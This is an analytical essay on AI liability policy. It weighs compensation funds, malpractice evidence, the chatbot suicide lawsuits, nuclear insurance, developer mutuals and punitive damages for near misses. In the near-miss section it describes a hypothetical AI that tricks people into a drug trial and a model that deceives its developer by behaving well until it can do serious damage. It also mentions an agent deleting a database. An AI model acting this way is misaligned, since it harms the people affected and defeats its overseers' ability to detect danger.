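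Because discovery can make developers reluctant to put damaging findings in writing, van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document their risks, or let a company use its records as evidence that it was careful.

A fund could publish a short report on every claim, which would reveal common problems that a few lawsuits might miss. It could also investigate serious cases in depth, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. The board can demand records and publishes what it finds, and federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of damages suits. An AI fund with similar powers and real independence could replace much of what discovery provides, but a fund that only checks forms and sends payments would not.

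### What happened when states capped malpractice awards

The best evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit improves safety comes from medicine. Many American states have capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, which makes suing less worthwhile. If the threat of lawsuits makes hospitals more careful, patients should suffer more preventable harm after a cap takes effect.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. They studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. In an earlier version that Engstrom reviewed, they compared these with 26 states that adopted no cap in those years. Injuries rose by 10% to 15% relative to the other states. The increase was gradual, as one would expect if hospitals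 slowly let their safety routines slip.

Deaths did not measurably rise. Zabinski and Black counted injuries from billing records, which miss many of them, and they accept that another change in health care or regulation could have caused the increase.

UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *California malpractice cap on noneconomic losses associated with 16% more adverse events* (2022) describes an analysis by Jack Needleman, who argues that California's Medicaid program could save up to $245 million a year if the state lifted or substantially raised its cap. That figure assumes a 16% fall in the $1.5 billion the program spent on preventable incidents. But reversing a 16% increase requires only a 14% fall, which would save about $207 million. Hospital safety also may not improve after repeal by as much as it declined after a cap was introduced.

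Most other research finds that malpractice liability has little effect on health care quality. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published from 1990 to 2019.

| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
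| Other measures of quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

These counts don't prove that lawsuits have no effect. If a cap raises injuries by 5%, but a study can measure the change only to within 10 percentage points, the study will usually report no significant effect.

Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, call the review's answer convincing but point to a problem with 21 of the studies, whose measures of liability risk included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so these studies could find bad care alongside heavy litigation even if litigation made doctors more careful. Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem. But doctors often don't know their state's malpractice law, so a small change to it may not affect how they work.

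In a newer review of over 100 pieces of evidence, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps generally didn't harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the research, and hospitals benefit from caps. But besides Zabinski and Black's study, the review includes one that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps, and another that found more complications in childbirth.

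A cap still lets patients sue. The closest medical equivalent to an exclusive remedy is in the American military, where active-duty service members cannot sue over treatment at a base hospital. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the economists Frakes and Gruber found this immunity led to fewer diagnostic procedures and lower inpatient spending, with no detectable effect on birth outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring about ending lawsuits, but the same hospitals treat service members' families, who can sue the government, so the threat of litigation may still influence how the staff treat everyone.

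The standard of care that courts require may affect safety more than the amount of damages they award. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved in areas where care had been poor after states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. They found no sign that treatment got worse after states capped damages. If a compensation fund were victims' only remedy, courts could no longer set such standards for AI developers through victims' lawsuits, so a regulator or the fund would have to set them.

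Taken together, the studies suggest that malpractice suits may prevent some nonfatal injuries. The evidence that they prevent deaths is weak.

### Are AI developers like doctors?

Malpractice is a hard test of whether lawsuits deter harm, because they put so little financial pressure on doctors. If fewer than 2% of negligently injured patients collect anything, doctors' cost share is below 0.02 even before insurance. Most doctors are insured, and Engstrom notes that a doctor's own claims rarely affect the premium. A cap on damages therefore reduces an incentive that was already close to zero. Many studies found no effect from caps, as this would predict, but Zabinski and Black surprisingly did find one.

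A leading AI developer would bear more of the cost. It has its own legal department, and it may have to pay large damages itself now that some insurers exclude AI. It can also respond by changing one product for millions of people, while a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of staff. Sage and Underhill expect liability to improve care more when it falls on hospitals than on individual doctors, which also suggests companies respond better.

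Apart from the threat of lawsuits, developers also have fewer reasons than surgeons to be careful. A surgeon meets her patients, belongs to a profession with its own ethics and can lose her license, whereas an engineer who trains a chatbot may never hear about a user it harmed.

On the other hand, a patient knows which hospital treated her, while a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. Contracts also limit many customers' claims. The malpractice studies therefore probably understate how much lawsuits deter AI developers when the harm is severe and obviously involves their product. For hidden or small harms, lawsuits may deter developers even less than they deter doctors.

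### The suits over chatbots and young users

When a young chatbot user dies, the chat logs often show which product was involved. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it.

| Date | Lawsuits | What the companies did or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sues Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
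| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI over other harms to children | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of the Florida suit go ahead | |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son | OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations |
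| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent; Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with several families on undisclosed terms | OpenAI starts to estimate users' ages on ChatGPT |

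The number of suits has kept growing. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one accusing OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against the company.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some influence. Both companies announced changes or admitted weaknesses at about the same time as the first suit against them, long before any court could have ordered them to pay. But safety features take more than a day to design and test, so Character.AI must have been working on its October 2024 changes before the suit. It may have expected a lawsuit or a damaging news story, or it may have planned the changes anyway.

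A year later, Character.AI made its largest change, a ban on companion chatbots for minors, while under pressure from several directions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbot companies, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before Character.AI announced its ban. The lawsuits probably contributed to some of this pressure by making the deaths widely known, but the dates can't show how much.

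Meta's experience suggests that lawsuits aren't always necessary to make a developer change its product. In August 2025 it began training its chatbots to avoid talking to teenagers about self-harm or romance, after Reuters reported on its internal rules and a senator opened an inquiry. It had not faced a comparable wave of suits over chatbot deaths.

It is even harder to know whether the changes saved lives. That would require comparing deaths among similar users before and after each change, and accounting for the growing number of chatbot users. The settlements don't help, because a company may settle a case it thinks it would win, and because they ended those cases before a trial could test the evidence in public.

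Much of the information in the newer complaints didn't come from discovery. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions about a hacking incident. Discovery can also be painful for the families, as in the Raine case, where OpenAI asked for a list of everyone who had attended the boy's memorial.

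State governments might still be able to sue AI developers if victims could not. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix report that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Discovery in state suits could reveal documents even if families had to claim from a fund. But states choose which companies to pursue, and the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they provide a less varied check on the industry than eight independent suits would.

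A fund would also struggle with these cases. It would still have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, which may have many causes, even though it wouldn't have to decide whether OpenAI was careless. No published schedule can settle that quickly, so these deaths are poor candidates for an exclusive remedy.

### Ways to keep some lawsuits

The simplest option is to bar no lawsuits. Victims could take the fund's money and still sue, with the court subtracting what they had already received. Or they could choose one or the other, as families did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress set up a compensation fund, and anyone who claimed from it gave up the right to sue the airlines. About 97% of the families of those killed took the money. A generous fund can therefore remove most of the threat of lawsuits without banning any, and it would then have to replace the lost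 pressure on developers through its own charges.

Haykel suggests giving developers immunity only from suits by customers who chose the product. The framing shop could no longer sue, but its contract had already limited its claim to $1,200, and the fund would pay it $30,000. The shop's own customer, who never dealt with the developer, could still sue over a lost picture. This option would preserve the threat of lawsuits where market pressure on developers is weakest, because bystanders can't switch to a safer product.

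A legislature could also allow lawsuits over the worst conduct. Many states let workers sue an employer that injured them intentionally, but they define intent differently. Ohio law presumes that an employer that deliberately removes a machine's safety guard meant to cause any resulting injury, unless the employer can show otherwise. California lets workers sue over the additional harm caused when an employer fraudulently conceals an injury and its link to the job. The California rule grew out of a 1980 case about a company accused of hiding a worker's asbestos disease from him.

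These exceptions would suit AI well. A developer that switched off a working confirmation step to make its agent faster would resemble the Ohio employer, while one that concealed reports of deleted databases would resemble the California employer. Experience rating gives developers a reason to hide claims, and the threat of a lawsuit for concealment would also help counter that temptation.

But victims can't easily prove concealment without discovery, and they can't get discovery unless they are allowed to sue. The fund's auditors could solve this by publishing any evidence of concealment they find. Lawyers would also describe ordinary mistakes as reckless, so a judge might need to screen cases early. Even with these measures, victims could not sue over ordinary carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers who are immune as long as they meet a set standard have less reason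 to exceed it.

California also punishes serious misconduct within its no-fault system. If an employer's serious and willful misconduct causes an injury, the worker's compensation rises by half, and the employer can't insure against the increase. Under a similar rule, the framing shop would receive $45,000 instead of $30,000, and the developer would have to pay the extra $15,000 itself.

The last option is for the fund to pay victims and then sue careless developers to recover the money. This would preserve discovery and public rulings without making victims wait. The fund could also bring cases that wouldn't be worth bringing for a single victim. The framing shop wouldn't spend $500,000 on experts to recover $40,000, but a fund that had paid $30,000 to each of 100 such shops could spend that much to recover $3 million. A single finding that the developer was careless might cover every claim.

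In the earlier example, developers met a negligence standard once they expected carelessness to cost them at least 37% of the harm. The fund paid for about 53% of the harm. If it charged a flat levy and could recover only what it had paid, it would have to win in about 69% of the cases where a developer had been careless to give developers that incentive. If it could sue for the full losses of everyone who claimed, 46% would be enough.

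A fund might not try hard enough to reach those figures. It can cover its costs by raising every developer's levy, which is easier than fighting a large member in court. The law could require the fund to sue within a fixed time or publish its reasons for not suing. If the fund declined, a victim could bring the case and keep part of the money. Similarly, American law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for fraud against it and receive up to 30% of the money recovered.

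## Could a fund deter AI catastrophes?

The research on workers' compensation covers injuries that employers can pay for. Even a death that costs $500,000 leaves most employers in business, and their later premiums reflect the cost. An AI disaster could cost more than any company is worth. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone could use AI to spread an even deadlier virus.

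### When the loss is larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion releases a model that causes a $5 trillion disaster. Even if a court or a fund took everything the developer had, the developer would pay only 16% of the loss. However a fund sets its charges after an accident, the cost share can't exceed this limit:

value of the company / size of the loss

In the earlier model of care, the developer accepts a higher probability of an accident as its cost share falls. With a cost share of 16%, it would accept a risk about six times as high as if it bore the whole loss. It would also have no financial reason to make the disaster somewhat smaller. Releasing the AI model to fewer people at first might cut the loss from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, but the developer would be bankrupt either way.

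The true share would probably be below 16%. Much of an AI company's value depends on future sales, which might collapse after a disaster. Trout adds that start-ups' main assets are often algorithms, reputation and skilled staff. Victims can't easily turn these into money, and the staff can leave for a competitor.

A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. Trout thinks this expectation weakens deterrence when a disaster would force an emergency response and the industry seems vital to the economy or national security. AI's economic importance makes a rescue more plausible. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500 stock index's returns since ChatGPT's launch. If the developer's owners expected a rescue to preserve half of its value, they would have only $400 billion at stake, or 8% of the loss. But Trout notes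 that the government gave little lasting help to the companies responsible for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and that a developer might face a public backlash instead of a rescue.

Charging the developer before a disaster could get around the limit on what it can pay afterward. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance each year, the charge would equal the expected loss of $5 billion a year, which a company worth $800 billion could probably afford. Halving the risk would save the company $2.5 billion a year. No fund could pay out $5 trillion, so the charge would be more like a tax than an insurance premium. It could also cover the risk of extinction, after which nobody could sue or collect. But the charge would depend on an estimated probability, perhaps from the expert survey that Trout proposed.

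Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, and puts more weight on competition and overconfidence. He doesn't think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. But those sums are small next to $5 trillion, so his example doesn't show how Altman and Musk would respond if much more money were at stake.

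### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s, when electric companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged them to invest by capping their liability to the public. The act also created a system for paying victims. After the most serious accidents, they don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the plant's coverage pays even if a supplier was at fault. According to the American Nuclear Society, a single federal court can hear all the claims, and the government's authority to support the system lasts through 2065.

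The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives these limits for a single accident:

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, from premiums the operator pays every year | $500 million |
| Shared pool | The operators of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Total | | $15.5 billion |

If the damage exceeds the total, Congress has to decide whether to provide more. An accident that did as much damage as Hurricane Katrina would cost eight times the total.

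Suppose a reactor accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and operators split the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. An operator with one reactor therefore pays 1% of the damage whether or not it caused the accident. The shared pool compensates victims but gives each operator little direct reason to be careful.

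The private insurance does more to reward care. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that covers harm to the public, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants, and a poor rating can raise a plant's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and an industry safety index, so they probably reflect real differences in safety. But the insurers pay at most $500 million per accident, so their premiums don't need to cover the much larger losses above that.

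### What changed after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the staff in Pennsylvania.

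Little radiation escaped in the Three Mile Island accident. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far less than the roughly $1 billion it cost to clean up the reactor. The owner therefore had a strong reason to protect the plant even without liability to the public. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because its model could cause a disaster elsewhere without damaging its own equipment.

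The accident happened even though American Nuclear Insurers already covered the industry and Congress had added the shared pool in 1975. Nobody can tell how many accidents would have happened without the insurers. But neither the insurance nor the pool had led operators to create an effective body to police one another.

After the accident, operators realized that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practices. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures. NEIL requires its customers to join INPO and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

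INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it can be forceful. When one plant owner ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout considers INPO an unusually successful case of self-regulation. It shows that companies can build a strong inspection system when they all fear the same accident. But it's unclear how much pooling money contributed, because the government tightened its rules on training and equipment during the same period. INPO could also threaten to involve the federal regulator, which licensed every plant and could shut one down.

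NEIL is also an imperfect model for AI. It mainly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a reactor, while a mutual for AI disasters would have to cover harm to people outside it. In 1980, most American electric companies were regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly.

Shared fear can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence emerged that embarrassed both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to end the case, and they abruptly settled.

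### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes only

Trout would require the few frontier AI developers to insure against named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive has little independence from it.

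Insurance would make developers pay an annual premium for a distant risk. It would also give insurers a financial reason to study that risk. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that this would counter a bias in the industry, since the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks.

But the premium would reflect only what the insurer could lose. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a $2 billion policy would cost the insurer an average of $2 million a year, while society's expected loss would be $5 billion. Even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly, halving it would save the developer only $1 million a year. The actual premium might be much higher. Insurers told Trout they would charge about 6% to 10% of the amount covered for smaller policies of this kind, and at those rates $2 billion of coverage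 would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Most of that would reflect uncertainty about the risk, so a developer couldn't count on lowering the premium much by being careful.

Larger policies would help only a little. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion, or 0.4% of the loss in the example. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. These could still be valuable if the precautions that prevent a $2 billion accident also prevent a much larger one.

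Even this limited coverage would be hard to price. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could accurately judge how dangerous each developer is. Trout accepts this would be difficult, but argues that an insurer can require a sensible precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use more than a password to log in. Premiums based on a developer's size would be crude, but they might at least discourage developers from releasing models too quickly or too widely.

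Trout finds that insurers have coped fairly well with catastrophes they had considered in advance and badly with those they hadn't. Life insurers, which plan for pandemics, came through COVID-19 reasonably well, but insurers that covered lost business had not expected long lockdowns. Before September 11, 2001, ordinary business policies typically covered terrorism at no extra cost. After the attacks, the price of each dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

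*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks, so that they consider the danger earlier. This could reveal large gaps in coverage, but an estimate for the whole industry wouldn't show which developer was most likely to cause a disaster.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but take their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors might demand 6 percentage points of extra interest on one developer's bond and 3 on another's, which would give the riskier developer a reason to improve. Trout and colleagues warn that investors know much less than developers about the models, so someone would still have to inspect the models. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber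 insurance coverage.

In his 2024 paper, Trout also recommends capping developers' liability, as the nuclear system does, so that they can get insurance. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, and that a cap far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. But for the $800 billion developer, a $200 billion cap would reduce its maximum payment from 16% of the loss to 4%. A cap can therefore weaken deterrence for a large company, although it can strengthen deterrence for a small one when combined with compulsory insurance.

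### A mutual owned by developers

Commercial insurers may refuse to sell such large policies. In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed that the leading developers form a mutual to insure one another. It would enforce safety standards, pay for shared research and have members review each other's incidents. Trout, Kvist and Dattani's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how an earlier mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build with brick.

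Suppose five equal members share every payment, and one causes a $10 billion accident. Each pays $2 billion, so each has a reason to check on the others. But the member that caused the accident also pays only $2 billion, whereas without insurance it might have paid the full $10 billion. Inspections and premiums based on risk would have to make up for its weaker incentive to prevent accidents.

The mutual has a clearer advantage in funding shared research. If a $300 million project would save each of the mutual's five members $100 million, no member would pay for it alone. The mutual should fund it because the members would save $500 million in total.

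Members could also abuse the arrangement by writing standards that delay a rival's product or keep start-ups out of the market. They might go easy on one another to avoid harsh inspections of their own. Trout thinks a law requiring insurance could let developers cooperate on safety without exposing them to antitrust suits, which target illegal agreements between competitors. The law would have to limit this protection to cooperation on safety. It could also require the mutual to put outsiders on its board and give its inspection reports to a regulator.

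Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients. But an AI mutual's inspectors would see trade secrets, so it might need independent inspectors rather than engineers on loan from other members, even if the outsiders knew less about the technology.

Developers may prefer to set standards without sharing each other's losses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers. It could adopt many of the same rules as a mutual. But unless it also insured its members, they wouldn't pay for one another's accidents, so they would have less reason to enforce the rules.

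### Making other developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer can't. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state programs in which surviving insurers help pay a failed insurer's customers. If five developers were worth $800 billion each, together they could in principle pay $4 trillion of the $5 trillion loss, or 80%, compared with 16% if the responsible developer paid alone.

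Each developer would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. A developer that invented a better way to detect dangerous behavior might share it with them, since a rival's accident could cost it billions. Friedman would base each developer's share of the cost on its estimated risk, using factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. This formula, like a levy on computing power or revenue, would do little to reward care unless it also included safety test results.

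A developer might take less care if it expected its competitors to help pay for a catastrophe it caused. To prevent this, Friedman would usually charge the others only after the responsible developer could pay no more. That developer would then have as much to lose as it does now, and victims would receive more. But he also suggests sparing a developer from bankruptcy in some cases, for instance if it was close to an important safety discovery. Any such exception would give developers reason to hope for special treatment.

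Free-riding is another problem. Suppose monitoring one developer costs $100 million a year and cuts the expected bills of the other four by $75 million each. The four would save $300 million in total, but each would rather let someone else pay for the monitoring. Friedman expects developers to solve this by making safety agreements or forming a mutual, with an antitrust exemption if necessary.

Trout's nuclear example casts doubt on this. From 1975, operators had to help pay for one another's accidents, but they didn't build an effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. Companies may find it too easy to ignore a payment that is due only after a disaster. Requiring AI developers to pay premiums in advance would address this better than waiting for them to regulate themselves.

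The government might also be unwilling to collect. Taking $4 trillion would bankrupt all five developers, and a government reluctant to let one leading developer fail would hardly want to lose all of them. The threat to collect is more believable for a $1 trillion disaster, because the responsible developer would pay $800 billion and the other four would owe $50 billion each.

### Penalties for near misses

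In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making a developer pay punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it tricks people into joining. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The court would award them compensation and add punitive damages for the much larger disaster such a system could have caused.

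Penalties for smaller accidents give developers a reason to prevent even disasters that nobody could pay for afterward, including extinction. If 1,000 smaller accidents happen for every $5 trillion disaster, a penalty of $5 billion per accident would cover the whole risk, and a large developer could pay that. If only ten happen for every disaster, the penalty would have to be $500 billion. If penalties were limited to the $20 billion that insurers could cover, they would cover the full risk only if at least 250 accidents happened for every disaster.

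Weil accepts that the method fails if warnings are rare. Warnings may be rarest for the most dangerous systems, since a model that could deceive its developer might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage. In that case, he says, society may need a regulator that approves models before release, much as the FDA approves drugs.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Suppose PocketOS sued over its deleted database, and one expert testified that the agent's behavior showed a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The extra damages would be $5 million. Another expert might put the chance at one in 100,000, raising the damages to $50 million. Weil wants researchers to develop better methods for estimating these risks, but a jury would currently have little basis for choosing between the two figures.

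Large penalties would give developers a strong reason to hide accidents or settle them quietly. This is less of a problem than it would be with a charge for every near miss, because Weil's penalties apply only when an accident has harmed someone who can sue.

A fund that barred all lawsuits would eliminate punitive damages unless it imposed a similar charge itself. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages more often, but Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning them would make catastrophic risks easier to insure.

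### Would insurance displace direct regulation?

Congress might see less need to regulate developers once they had insurance. Trout considers this a serious concern, and he wrote in a 2024 paper that compulsory insurance can't fully replace regulation. But he also thinks insurers can help regulators by testing safety measures that the government later requires. For example, insurers lobbied for a wider airbag requirement, which helped turn a private safety measure into a public rule.

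The liability rule affects whether an insurer would support stricter standards. Under a negligence rule, an insurer saves money if courts expect little care from its customers. An insurer that covered every leading developer might therefore oppose research that would raise the accepted standard. A no-fault rule would remove this incentive, because the insurer would have to pay regardless of the standard.

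Insurers could also lobby for limits on what victims can claim. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had influenced them. This is only weak reassurance about an AI mutual, because developers would own it. They might have more political influence than ordinary insurers, and they would benefit directly from weaker regulation.

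A mutual or fund could give its inspection reports to a government regulator, which could block any release the inspectors considered too dangerous. A private insurer can refuse to cover a model, but this stops the release only if the law bans uninsured models and someone enforces the ban. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to check the safety of AI models with industry input.

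The power to block a release matters most when the charge might be badly wrong. A developer would pay a $5 billion annual charge to release a model that earned it $50 billion a year. But if the true risk were 20 times the fund's estimate, the expected harm would be $100 billion a year. An error that large is plausible, since the two 1970s estimates of reactor accidents differed by a factor of 50.
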